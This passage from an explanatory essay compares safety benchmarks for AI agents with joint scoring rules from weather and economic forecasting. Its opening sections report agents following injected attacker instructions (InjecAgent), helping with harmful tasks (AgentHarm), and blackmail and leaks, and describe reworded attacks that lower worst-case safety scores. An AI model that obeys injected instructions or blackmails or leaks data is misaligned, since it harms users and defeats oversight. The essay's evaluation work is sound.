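| InjecAgent robustness | 0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | 0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) |
| AgentHarm safety | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) | 0.72 (0.17 to 0.97) |

Eight of the nine intervals include zero, but they are too wide to rule out much. With 18 models, a study like this has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is at least about 0.62.

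The exception is AgentHarm's correlation of 0.72 with resisting jailbreaks. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the correlation mostly shows that two similar tests agree. It also depends on how two models with no usable AgentHarm result would have scored. If both had scored 0.90, the interval would run from −0.22 to 0.90.

Before any adjustment, capability correlated with task success at 0.60, with avoiding blackmail and leaks at −0.44, and with resisting jailbreaks at 0.08. When Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to about 40 models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks changed to −0.16, and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose to 0.34. OpenAI's more capable models were better at avoiding blackmail and leaks (0.59 across eight models), while Mistral's were worse (−1.00 across only four). An evaluator who adjusts every model's score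 by the same formula assumes a stable relationship between safety and capability, which these figures do little to support. The adjustment would also leave some of an agent's capability in its score, because MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning, not tool use.

### A formula that counts capability as a risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and its Code of Practice lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) grades 18 models on these risks using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The dashboard comes from a research group called EuroSafeAI and has no official status.

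A slider on the dashboard sets how much capability counts. The formula is a weighted geometric mean,

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of capability tests) and w is the weight on capability. At w = 0, the score is the safety score alone. At w = 1, it depends only on how weak the model is.

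The strong model from earlier has s = 90 and 100 − c = 40, while the weak one has s = 70 and 100 − c = 80.

| Weight on capability, w | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.10 | 83.0 | 70.9 |
| 0.25 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| 0.27 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| 0.50 | 60.0 | 74.8 |
| 0.75 | 49.0 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 80.0 |

To find exactly where the ranking flips, set the two scores equal and take logarithms:

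w = ln(90/70) / [ln(90/70) + ln(80/40)] ≈ 0.266.

The strong model ranks first until the weight rises above that value, when the weak model takes first place. Emmerson and colleagues let users move the slider because, they say, doing so can substantially change the order of real models.

The argument for counting capability is that the same propensity does more harm in a stronger system. If two models each comply with 1% of requests for help with a cyberattack, the one whose code works is more dangerous. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, reports in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models in 2025 but were about as safe. A ranking that left out capability would have rated the two groups about the same.

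However, the dashboard's formula doesn't calculate expected harm, which is the failure rate multiplied by the harm each failure does. The strong model fails 10% of the time and the weak one 30%, so the strong one does more harm only if its failures are more than three times as bad. A model that never failed would do no harm, however capable it was. But under the formula with w = 0.25, a model with a capability score of 80 can't score above 66.9, even with a perfect safety score of 100, so it would rank below both of the invented models.

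A reasonable argument for penalising capability is that tests miss some failures, and the missed ones matter more in a strong model. But the right value of w would then depend on how many failures the tests miss, which is hard to measure. The formula also penalises general capability, whether or not it is dangerous. The dashboard shows WMDP results, which are closer to the knowledge an attacker would need, but leaves them out of the grades.

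The main counterargument is that a model can look safe just because it is weak. At w = 1, a model that could do nothing would score 100. Weak models can also do well on some safety tests without a capability term. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, although it got only 30% on GPQA. Yet it followed the attacker's instructions in about two thirds of its valid InjecAgent outputs. Weakness doesn't guarantee a good AgentHarm score, since Mistral-Nemo had the lowest GPQA result of the 18 and scored only 0.35. But an evaluator who included AgentHarm in s and then marked strong models down could reward the same weakness twice.

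### The worst-case option

Users of the dashboard can also switch from average to worst-case scores. Emmerson and colleagues give each item to a model in several forms. They reword it, change its tone, reframe the question, ask the model to reconsider its answer, and embed the request in a longer scenario with documents and a system prompt. The average score uses the results from all the forms, while the worst-case score averages only the lowest result for each item.

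Worst-case scoring is a form of joint scoring because it combines each item's results across forms before averaging over items. A model's worst-case score equals its average score if it fails the same items in every form, and is lower if it fails different items in different forms.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.70 | 65.35 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.52 | 65.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.42 | 35.83 |
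| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 |

Worst-case scores were 14.8 to 36.6 points lower than average scores across the 18 models. Only 5 of the 153 pairs of models changed order, and three of those pairs were close on both measures. The other two involved Llama 3.1 8B. It was level with Gemma 4 31B on average but 14 points behind in the worst case, so an attacker who can reword a request is much more likely to succeed against Llama than against Gemma.

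The lowest result is also the most vulnerable to mistakes, because a single faulty rewrite or marking error can set an item's worst-case score, whereas an average dilutes it. A human rater compared a sample of rewritten items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Adding forms can lower the worst case but never raise it, so scores from tests with different numbers of forms aren't comparable.

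### Using capability without blending it in

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes treating capability and safety as separate triggers for regulation. Every model would first take fairly cheap capability tests, along with checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and any intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more expensive safety tests. The study was written for the European Commission's research centre but doesn't represent the Commission's position.

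This saves money and avoids choosing w, but the first stage could miss some of the models that worry Vanschoren most. The same study warns that a model below the frontier might still help with cyberattacks or nuclear attacks. Such a model would generally not undergo the tests designed to catch it if it fell below the threshold, passed the early checks and had no sensitive use planned.

Concordia AI instead identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Of the two invented models, the strong one is more capable and the weak one is less safe, so both would be on the frontier and neither would rank above the other.

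## What weather forecasters learned from joint scores

A coastal flood forecast can give every town the right probability and still be wrong about which towns will flood together. Suppose two towns each have a 10% chance of flooding tonight and the county has one pumping crew. If the floods always coincide, the county is a crew short on 10% of such nights, but if they never do, one crew is always enough. Scoring each town separately can't distinguish a forecast of the first case from a forecast of the second, just as separate failure rates can't show whether an AI model's failures coincide.

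*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) describes compound weather events, in which several hazards combine to do great damage even if none is extreme alone. Testing forecasts of these combinations requires scores that evaluate all the outcomes together. Forecasters have several such scores, and have argued for more than a decade about how well each one detects errors in the predicted dependence between outcomes.

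### Three joint scores

A weather forecast is often an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes called members. Each member gives a value for every station, so the ensemble shows which values tend to occur together.

The energy score extends the CRPS to such lists. It replaces the distance between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, written ‖·‖:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

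The other symbols mean the same as in the CRPS formula. The energy score is strictly proper.

The variogram score uses the gaps between pairs of stations:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The sum runs over pairs of stations i and j, wᵢⱼ is the weight on each pair, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. A forecast scores well if it predicts the typical size of each gap.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's means, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together:

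DSS(F, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The first term penalises a wide forecast. The second penalises an outcome far from the mean, and more heavily if the forecast's spread and correlations made that outcome unlikely. For a normal distribution, the two terms together are equivalent to the log score.

Lower is better on all three scores. Suppose the water at two stations rises 4 feet above normal, so y = (4, 4). The table shows the scores for four invented forecasts, each of which gives its listed outcomes equal probability. The variogram score uses p = 0.5 and a weight of 1, and counts the pair of stations once.

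| Forecast | Possible outcomes (feet) | Sum of the two CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | (0, 0), (4, 4) | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Independent | (0, 0), (0, 4), (4, 0), (4, 4) | 2 | 1.71 | 1 |
| Opposite | (0, 4), (4, 0) | 2 | 2.59 | 4 |
| Together, 10 feet too high | (10, 10), (14, 14) | 14 | 9.90 | 0 |

In the "opposite" forecast, both members are 4 feet from the actual outcome, so the first term of the energy score is 4. Two draws from the forecast are identical half the time and √32 = 5.66 feet apart the other half, for an average of 2.83. Subtracting half of that average gives an energy score of 4 − 1.41 = 2.59. The variogram score compares the square roots of the actual and forecast gaps between the stations. The actual gap was 0 and the forecast gap is always 4, so the score is (0 − 2)² = 4.

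The top three forecasts have the same CRPS because they make the same prediction for each station considered separately. Both joint scores separate them, but one night isn't enough to tell which forecast is right. If only one station had flooded, "opposite" would have tied or beaten the other two on both scores, so forecasters average the scores over many dates.

The bottom row shows why the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. The true distribution gets the best expected score, but so does the same distribution shifted up 10 feet at both stations, because the score uses only the expected size of the gaps between stations. The score also ignores the direction of a gap, so a forecast that always puts Boston 4 feet above New York scores the same as one that always puts New York 4 feet above Boston.

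The Dawid–Sebastiani score isn't strictly proper either, because it gives the same score to any two forecasts with the same means and covariances. It is undefined for the "together" forecast, because perfect correlation makes the determinant of Σ zero.

### The dispute over the energy score

A strictly proper score always ranks the true forecast best on average, but a bad forecast may score almost as well. Pinson and Tastu (2013) tested how large the difference is in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*. They simulated 1,000 outcomes of two normally distributed variables. One forecaster knew the true distribution, while the other got the mean, the variance or the correlation wrong. Each forecast consisted of 1,000 draws.

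Errors in the correlation hardly changed the energy score. When the variables were perfectly correlated, a forecaster who treated them as independent scored only about 7% worse. When the true correlation was 0.8, assuming independence worsened the score by less than 4%, and predicting a correlation of 0.4 worsened it by less than 2%. Errors in the mean had a far larger effect. The score also worsened faster when a forecaster overstated the correlation than when they understated it, which Pinson and Tastu thought would discourage forecasters from abandoning the assumption of independence.

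Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed the variogram score in response. In simulations, it was much better than the energy score at distinguishing right from wrong correlations, and wind-speed forecasts for five wind parks in Colorado supported this. Scheuerer and Hamill also suggested giving more weight to pairs of nearby stations because, as Pic and colleagues explain, dependence usually fades with distance and distant pairs mostly add noise.

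Ziel and Berk objected that a percentage change is the wrong way to judge a score. Adding 100 to every energy score would make all the percentages tiny without changing any ranking. What matters is whether the gap between two forecasts is large compared with how much it varies from date to date. The Diebold–Mariano test measures this. If Δ is the difference between two forecasts' scores on one date, the statistic over N dates is

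DM = mean(Δ) / (standard deviation of Δ / √N),

with a correction if the differences on nearby dates are related. A value above about 2 is hard to put down to chance.

Ziel and Berk repeated the 2013 experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast. The middle column below shows how much worse each score became when the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3. The last column lists the forecast correlations that gave a DM statistic of about 4 or more when the true correlation was 0.

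| Score | Percentage change | Forecast correlations clearly detected as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5% | −0.5 or lower, 0.4 or higher |
| Variogram | 25% | −0.5 or lower, 0.6 or higher |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | About 175% | −0.4 or lower, 0.4 or higher |

The variogram score looks five times as sensitive as the energy score when measured by percentage change. But the energy score is slightly better here by the DM test, and almost as good as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is especially suited to normal distributions. The variogram score did better when the true correlation was strongly positive.

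They also adapted Scheuerer and Hamill's simulations, using two variables with a correlation of 0.71 and six faults that were equally serious as measured by likelihood. The energy score detected all six, with average Diebold-Mariano statistics of about 3 to 8. The variogram score missed a fault that shifted both variables equally, because its formula uses only the difference between them.

Their last simulation was about electricity use. Someone showers once every morning, at 6:00, 7:00 or 8:00, and each shower causes a peak in demand. One forecast gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a peak. The probability is right for each hour, but the forecast implies no shower on 30% of mornings and three showers on 4%. The CRPS did not distinguish it from the correct forecast. The energy score detected this forecast and six other wrong ones, while the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani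 scores each missed at least one. However, the energy score needed large ensembles, whereas the variogram score was fairly stable with 16 or 32 members.

Ziel and Berk also proposed a new score that measures the marginals and the dependence separately and then multiplies them:

marginal-copula score = (weighted sum of the CRPS) × (score of the copula).

They isolate the copula by converting each value to its percentile within its own distribution, which leaves only the dependence between variables. They can then score the percentiles jointly, for example with the energy score. They multiply the two parts because a CRPS has units, such as feet, and a copula score has none, so a sum would depend on the units chosen.

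In the repeated 2013 experiment, the new score changed by 12%, compared with 5% for the energy score. But its Diebold-Mariano statistics were lower, so by Ziel and Berk's preferred test it was worse at detecting wrong correlations than the energy score, which they were defending.

### Sea levels at eight stations

These experiments mostly used two or three variables and forecasts with known faults. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (August 2026), Howard and Barnes examined a forecast with more variables and an unknown fault. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to predict weekly sea level at eight tide-gauge stations on the US East Coast, from Eastport in Maine to Key West in Florida. The model predicts all eight stations at once, so its ensemble also forecasts how their sea levels vary together.

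The training data covered 1993 to 2018. Howard and Barnes tested the model on 184 start dates from 2022 to 2025, with 500 members per forecast and lead times of 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks. They took the sea levels from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past conditions by combining observations with a physical model.

They reported each result as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecast's average score / reference's average score).

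The reference was 500 random draws from past sea levels at the same time of year. Skill is positive if the AI model did better than those draws and negative if it did worse.

| Score | The AI model's skill |
|---|---|
| CRPS | Positive at every station and all four lead times |
| Energy | Positive at short lead times; slightly negative at 8 and 12 weeks, but not significantly |
| Variogram | Negative at all four lead times |

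A forecaster who scored the stations separately would choose the AI model, while one who used the variogram score would choose random draws from history. The energy score did not clearly reveal a problem, even though it is a joint score.

To find out why, Howard and Barnes randomly shuffled the 500 values at each station, independently of the other stations. This removes the dependence between stations but leaves each station's CRPS unchanged, so the change in a joint score shows how much the dependence contributed to it. For example, shuffling the invented "together" forecast would turn it into roughly the "independent" one, raising its energy score from 1.41 to 1.71 and its variogram score from 0 to 1.

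They shuffled both the AI ensemble and the historical draws. The dependence between stations improved the AI model's energy score only a little, and only slightly more than it improved the score of the historical draws. It improved the AI model's variogram score much more than that of the historical draws at every lead time. The model had therefore learned something useful about how the stations vary together, but its forecasts still scored worse overall.

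Nearly all pairs of stations had negative variogram skill. The worst pair by far was Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Howard and Barnes think the model may exaggerate this correlation. Bias could also explain the result, because the variogram score gets worse when a forecast is too high at one station and too low at another. The real difference in sea level between these two stations is usually tiny, so even a small bias could worsen the score a lot. Correcting each station's distribution and repeating the test would help separate the two explanations.

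### A simplified atmosphere

A lack of training data could also explain the poor variogram skill. Howard and Barnes tested this with Lorenz-96, a set of equations that researchers often use as a simplified atmosphere. It has 40 variables arranged in a ring, behaves chaotically, and can generate as much data as needed.

The researchers trained diffusion models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of weather. For comparison, the main historical record for training weather models covers about 86 years. Five days ahead, both CRPS and variogram skill improved with more data, but CRPS skill was always higher. Ten days ahead, CRPS skill kept improving with more data while variogram skill stayed near zero. Fifteen days ahead, the forecasts had little skill on either score. A simple linear regression showed a similar pattern, so the gap isn't unique to diffusion models.

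Howard and Barnes then compared different kinds of forecast five days ahead by dividing each one's variogram skill by its CRPS skill. A ratio of 1 means the two skills are equal.

| Forecast | Variogram skill / CRPS skill |
|---|---|
| The true equations, with tiny errors in the starting conditions | 1.02 |
| The true equations, with larger starting errors to match the diffusion model's spread | 0.91 |
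| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| AI model that gives one answer per input, run from varied starting conditions | 0.42 to 0.58 |

They conclude that the fault comes from learning a forecast model from data. The fairest comparison is between 0.91 and 0.75, because those two ensembles have the same spread. Even that comparison favours the physical approach, which used the exact equations that generated the data. Real physics-based weather models only approximate the atmosphere, so they might show a larger gap.

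### A model trained only on separate scores

Google DeepMind had already shown that an AI model can learn a lot about dependence even when its training objective doesn't reward doing so. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a global weather model, FGN, to minimise the CRPS of each variable at each location separately. They compared it with DeepMind's earlier GenCast, which was trained explicitly to model the joint distribution of the next weather map.

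| What the CRPS measured, in forecasts for 2023 | FGN's average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single variables at single locations | 6.5% |
| Averages over a region | 8.7% |
| Maximums over a region | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, calculated from its east–west and north–south parts | 4.8% |
| Difference in height between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

The results in the last four rows depend on how the forecast values vary together. The evaluators combine several values within each ensemble member and then score the result, much as agent benchmarks combine several checks within each episode. The regions ranged from 120 to 3,828 km across. FGN also predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than GenCast, with about a day's advantage for forecasts three to five and a half days ahead.

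Alet and colleagues think the explanation is how FGN produces different ensemble members. At each step, all the randomness in a forecast of 87 million values comes from just 32 random numbers, which the model uses in the same way across the whole globe. Changing one number changes the forecast everywhere in a coordinated way, so the model can't easily vary each location independently. They speculate that learning how locations vary together is therefore the easiest way for the model to score well everywhere.

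Nothing guarantees this because, as Alet and colleagues point out, separate models for each location could minimise every CRPS and still contain no spatial correlation. FGN's maps also sometimes have faint honeycomb patterns, possibly because 32 numbers are too few and force false correlations between neighbouring points.

These results don't contradict the sea-level study. FGN was compared with another AI model, not with random draws from history, and some of its regional improvement may come from better forecasts at each location. Alet and colleagues also used regional CRPS and other checks instead of the variogram score. FGN shows that training on separate scores can produce good dependence, but joint tests were needed to detect it.

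### Scores for large and small scales

In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (July 2026), Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield found little sign that training on a joint score gives better joint forecasts than training on separate scores. They trained three versions of a global model with the same design and data. One minimised the CRPS at each point, one minimised an energy score for the whole map, and one minimised energy scores for small neighbourhoods.

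Local scores can miss errors in how distant places vary together, so the neighbourhood version also included a small contribution from the whole-map score, which made the combined score strictly proper.

Outside the tropics, the three versions were about equally good. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version did best and the whole-map version was slightly worse than the others. Lang and colleagues reached the same conclusions whether they checked the forecasts with the CRPS or with either energy score.

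They then trained 12 smaller models to see how realistic the maps looked at different scales. Both the plain CRPS and the whole-map energy score gave poor control over small-scale detail. The remedy was to make the score "scale-aware". One method smooths each map by different amounts to separate broad patterns from fine detail, scores each scale separately, and adds up the results:

total = Σ (weight of scale k) × (score at scale k).

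Every scale-aware method produced more realistic maps. Lang and colleagues found that the weights on different scales and variables could matter at least as much as the method of separating the scales. The choice of joint score mattered less. But the models were small and their training runs were short, and the results could differ at higher resolution.

### Why forecasters report several scores

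A change to a model can improve one score and worsen another, even when both scores measure dependence. In *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, Yi and Seo (2026) built a model that predicts five weather variables together at 96 South Korean stations. In one test, they relaxed a limit on how small the model's predicted uncertainty could be. The log score improved at all six lead times, but the energy score got worse at five of them.

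Yi and Seo also kept the forecast for each variable fixed and changed only the correlations, which avoids the problem of bias in the sea-level study. Treating the variables as independent made the log score clearly worse at every lead time. But it improved forecasts of one rare combination, hot and dry weather together, by 1.4% to 4.2% at lead times of six hours or more. A model can therefore capture dependence better overall and still be slightly worse at predicting the particular combination a user cares about.

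A small example from Ziel and Berk shows how much the choice of score can change a ranking. They used several simple models to forecast monthly airline passenger numbers from the 1950s, a year at a time. Three of the models below differ in how many past months they use. The last is a copy of the first, except that its random errors in successive months always rise and fall together.

| Months used | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
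|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.28 | 120.8 | 158,011 | 95.92 |
| 13 | 33.94 | 137.5 | 120,657 | 90.99 |
| Chosen automatically | 33.36 | 134.9 | 111,823 | 91.78 |
| 12, with deliberately wrong dependence | 28.32 | 197.3 | 205,513 | 683,635 |

The energy score ranks the 12-month model first, the variogram score ranks the automatic model first, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score ranks the 13-month model first. All three rate the altered copy worse than the original, which the CRPS can't do. But the variogram score ranks an altered copy of the automatic model (122,607) above the unaltered 12-month model. The example has only 19 overlapping forecast periods, too few to show which model is best.

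Even when disasters matter most, scoring only the dates on which one happened would make a proper score improper, because it would reward a forecaster for exaggerating the danger every time. Allen and colleagues solve this by transforming the forecast and the outcome before scoring them. If only water levels above 3 feet matter, for example, an evaluator can treat every lower level as 3 feet and then calculate the energy or variogram score as usual. This still penalizes false alarms but ignores differences between harmless levels. Allen and colleagues applied such weighted scores to forecasts of rainfall that could cause flooding.

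Scheuerer and Hamill, whom Pic and colleagues quote, "strongly recommend that several different scores be always considered before drawing conclusions." Ziel and Berk agree, even though they defend the energy score. A perfect forecast would do well on every proper score, so a bad result on any of them is a clue to what is wrong. They also advise scoring single variables and pairs, not just the full list, to locate the fault.

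## What economic forecasters learned from joint scores

Economists often forecast growth, inflation and interest rates together, because a decision about one depends on the others. *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (Gerard and Nimark, 2008) gives the example of a central bank that wants to know the probability that inflation and growth will both be below average in a year, which can't be worked out from separate forecasts of each.

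The standard tool is the vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from recent values of all of them. Each equation includes a random shock, and the shocks can be correlated. In the Bayesian version, the forecaster starts with prior beliefs, for example that next quarter will resemble this one, and updates them with data. Running the equations many times with different shocks gives a joint forecast, much like a weather ensemble.

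### The log score and its weaknesses

Economists often score these forecasts with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density f that the forecast gave to what happened. They add it up over all the dates in the test, and higher is better. *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026) describes software that can report it for single variables or for the whole system. For two variables x and y, the two versions are related by

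log f(x, y) = log f₁(x) + log f₂(y) + log c,

where c is the density of the forecast's copula at the outcome. The joint log score is therefore the sum of the separate log scores plus a term for dependence. If the forecast treats the variables as independent, c is 1 and the last term is zero.

The log score has some practical drawbacks, which Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) review in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. The score needs a density, which a set of simulated outcomes doesn't directly provide, and it gives no credit for high probability near the outcome. It also penalises surprises very heavily. If a forecast is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an outcome of 2 gives a negative log score of 2.9 and a CRPS of 1.5, while an outcome of 10 gives a negative log score of 50.9 and a CRPS of 9.4.

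Covid-19 produced surprises of that kind. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, compared a new model for the United States with a restricted version of it. The new model's total gain in log score for national output was 9.8 during the Great Inflation, but 1,108.2 during the pandemic, or 221.6 per quarter. A few quarters like those can determine the whole ranking, which is a good reason to report the CRPS for each variable as well, as Ferreira and colleagues did. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) also measures accuracy using the CRPS for each variable.

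### A constructed reversal

An invented example shows how scoring variables jointly can reverse a ranking of forecasts. Two normally distributed variables each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The "independent" forecast has the right distribution for each variable but sets their correlation to 0. The "wide" forecast has the right correlation but makes both standard deviations 50% too large. A forecast's loss is how far its expected log score falls below that of the true distribution.

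For one variable, a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation s has the log density

log f(y) = −½ log 2π − log s − y² / 2s².

Since y² averages 1, the loss compared with the true value of s = 1 is

log s + 1 / 2s² − ½.

The independent forecast has s = 1 and no loss. The wide forecast has s = 1.5, so its loss is 0.405 + 0.222 − 0.5 = 0.128 per variable, or 0.26 for both.

Scored jointly, the true distribution with correlation r has the log density

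−log 2π − ½ log(1 − r²) − (x² − 2rxy + y²) / 2(1 − r²).

The product xy averages r, so the last fraction averages (2 − 2r²) / 2(1 − r²) = 1. For the independent forecast, r is set to 0. The last fraction becomes (x² + y²)/2, which also averages 1, so the two expected scores differ only in the middle term. The loss is

−½ log(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51.

The wide forecast stretches the true distribution by 1.5 in both directions. This lowers the log density by 2 log 1.5 = 0.811 and shrinks the last fraction from 1 to 1/2.25 = 0.444. Its loss is 0.811 + 0.444 − 1 = 0.26, the same as before.

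The table adds three other scores. Each number is how much worse the forecast's expected score is than that of the true distribution.

| Score | Independent forecast | Wide forecast | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two log scores, added | 0 | 0.26 | Independent |
| Two CRPS, added | 0 | 0.06 | Independent |
| Joint log score | 0.51 | 0.26 | Wide |
| Energy score | 0.025 | 0.042 | Independent |
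| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.022 | Wide |

The energy score is a joint score, but it still ranks the independent forecast first. This fits Pinson and Tastu's finding that wrong correlations barely change the energy score. The independent forecast would also rank first on the joint log score if the true correlation were below about 0.63.

### Forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates

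Gerard and Nimark used the joint log score to combine 13 forecasting models for Australia. They weighted each model in proportion to the density it had assigned to the actual outcomes, multiplied over all the test quarters, so small differences build up quickly. In the constructed example, the wide forecast leads the independent forecast by 0.26 per quarter on the joint log score. If it kept that average lead over 27 quarters, it would get about 1,000 times the weight.

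When Gerard and Nimark jointly scored two-year-ahead forecasts of growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, one model received 84% of the weight. When they scored growth alone, no model received more than 20%, and five received more than 10%. Correlations between forecast errors seem to explain little of this difference, because the joint weights changed very little when they repeated the calculation with all those correlations set to zero.

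The weights were concentrated because the same models forecast all three variables well, and their advantages multiply. A model that gives each of three outcomes twice the density that another model does gets eight times the weight. Setting the correlations to zero showed this, much as shuffling the ensembles did in Howard and Barnes's sea-level study.

One of the 13 models, built from economic theory, had the same fault as the wide forecast. Its central forecasts of growth two years ahead had the smallest typical error of the three models Gerard and Nimark compared in detail (0.44 percentage points, against 0.46 and 0.48), but it received no weight at any horizon because its forecasts were far too spread out. The test covered at most 27 quarters, and Gerard and Nimark found little formal evidence that the weighted combination was better than the best single model or equal weights.

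Some recent work reports joint and single-variable scores side by side. *Minnesota BART* (Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) forecasts 22 US variables with regression trees and compares three sets of prior beliefs about which past values matter. The "baseline" prior treats all past values alike, the "sparse" prior favours using only a few, and the "Minnesota" prior favours recent ones.

| What the log score covers | Best prior | Second |
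|---|---|---|
| Growth | Minnesota | Not clearly stated |
| Central bank's interest rate | Sparse | Minnesota |
| Consumer prices, beyond the first quarter | Baseline | Minnesota |
| The variables jointly | Minnesota | Sparse |

The best prior for one variable is not always the best for all three jointly. But the Minnesota prior is first or a close second on each variable, so it might also win if the separate scores were added. Lima and colleagues don't report that sum, so their results can't show whether dependence between the variables changed the priors' ranking.

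Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, compared two Bayesian vector autoregressions on 116 quarters of US growth, inflation and interest rates. One model's equations could change over time, and the other's were fixed. The model with changing equations did better on the energy score for all three variables jointly and on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for each one, so joint scoring did not change the ranking.

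Its lead over the fixed version on the energy score was 6.2%, averaged over forecasts up to two years ahead, with a 90% interval from −2.3% to 14.7%. On the CRPS for growth, the lead was 4.4%, with an interval from −1.3% to 10.1%. Even with 29 years of data, both intervals include zero, so the fixed version could be slightly better, and the ranking could reverse by chance.

None of these comparisons shows a clear reversal caused by dependence. This may be because forecast errors are often only weakly correlated, as Gerard and Nimark found for Australia. By the formula above, ignoring a correlation of 0.2 lowers the expected log score by only 0.02, compared with 0.51 for a correlation of 0.8.

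### A reversal in interest rates

Interest rates on government bonds of different maturities move together much more closely, so the dependence between them should matter more. *Static and Dynamic Models for Multivariate Distribution Forecasts* (Alexander, Han and Meng, 2021) compared eight models' daily forecasts of US rates at eight maturities, from six months to 20 years.

The table shows three of the models. The GARCH models adjust their volatility forecasts after recent market shocks. CCC-GARCH keeps the correlations between rates constant, while DCC-GARCH lets them change. The factor-quantile model uses the past 250 days of data and is much simpler to fit. The first column of scores is the sum of the published CRPS for the eight maturities. Lower scores are better, and the columns use different units.

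| Model | Sum of eight CRPS | Energy | Variogram, p = 0.5 | Variogram, p = 1 | Variogram, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-quantile | 20.57 | 87.59 | 66.62 | 9.15 | 30.39 |
| CCC-GARCH | 23.86 | 87.49 | 49.64 | 7.21 | 54.05 |
| DCC-GARCH | 23.90 | 87.89 | 45.86 | 6.41 | 58.04 |

DCC-GARCH ranks last of eight models on the summed CRPS. On the variogram score, it ranks first with p = 0.5 or 1 but last with p = 2. CCC-GARCH narrowly leads on the energy score, but its lead over the factor-quantile model is not statistically significant.

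This is a real reversal, but there is reason for caution because Alexander, Han and Meng had trouble fitting the GARCH models and sometimes had to replace faulty estimates with earlier ones. For the one-year rate, both GARCH models had a CRPS about twice that of the other models, which may be a sign of such problems.

The direction of the reversal also depends on the period. From 2015 to 2018, DCC-GARCH was among the statistically best models on the CRPS for six of the eight maturities, but not on any of the four joint scores. The factor-quantile model was among the best on the CRPS for only three maturities, but on three of the four joint scores. Alexander, Han and Meng leave the question of why the scores disagree to later research.

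### Which joint score finds the right model

Joint scores can disagree, so Alexander, Coulon and colleagues tested which one makes fewer mistakes, using the same kinds of models fitted to exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices. They treated each of the eight models in turn as the truth, simulated 5,000 outcomes from it at quarterly intervals, and scored all eight models' forecasts.

The error rate in the table is how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single simulated outcome when DCC-GARCH was the true model. The last column shows how large the models' scores were relative to the true model's, averaged over all the choices of true model and data.

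| Score | Error rate | Average score relative to the true model's |
|---|---|---|
| Variogram, p = 0.5 | 31–32% | 2.79 |
| Variogram, p = 1 | 39–42% | 5.30 |
| Energy | 39–42% | 1.23 |
| Variogram, p = 2 | 50–54% | 78.13 |

The variogram score with p = 0.5 had the lowest error rate, and Alexander, Coulon and colleagues judged it the best overall. With p = 2, the score separated the models by the widest margin on average but gave the wrong one the better score about half the time. Squaring the gaps between variables lets a few very large values dominate the average. This supports Ziel and Berk's objection to judging a score by how much it changes in percentage terms.

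Errors become rarer as a test includes more outcomes. But with 100 outcomes, even the variogram score with p = 0.5 sometimes ranked CCC-GARCH above DCC-GARCH when DCC-GARCH was the true model.

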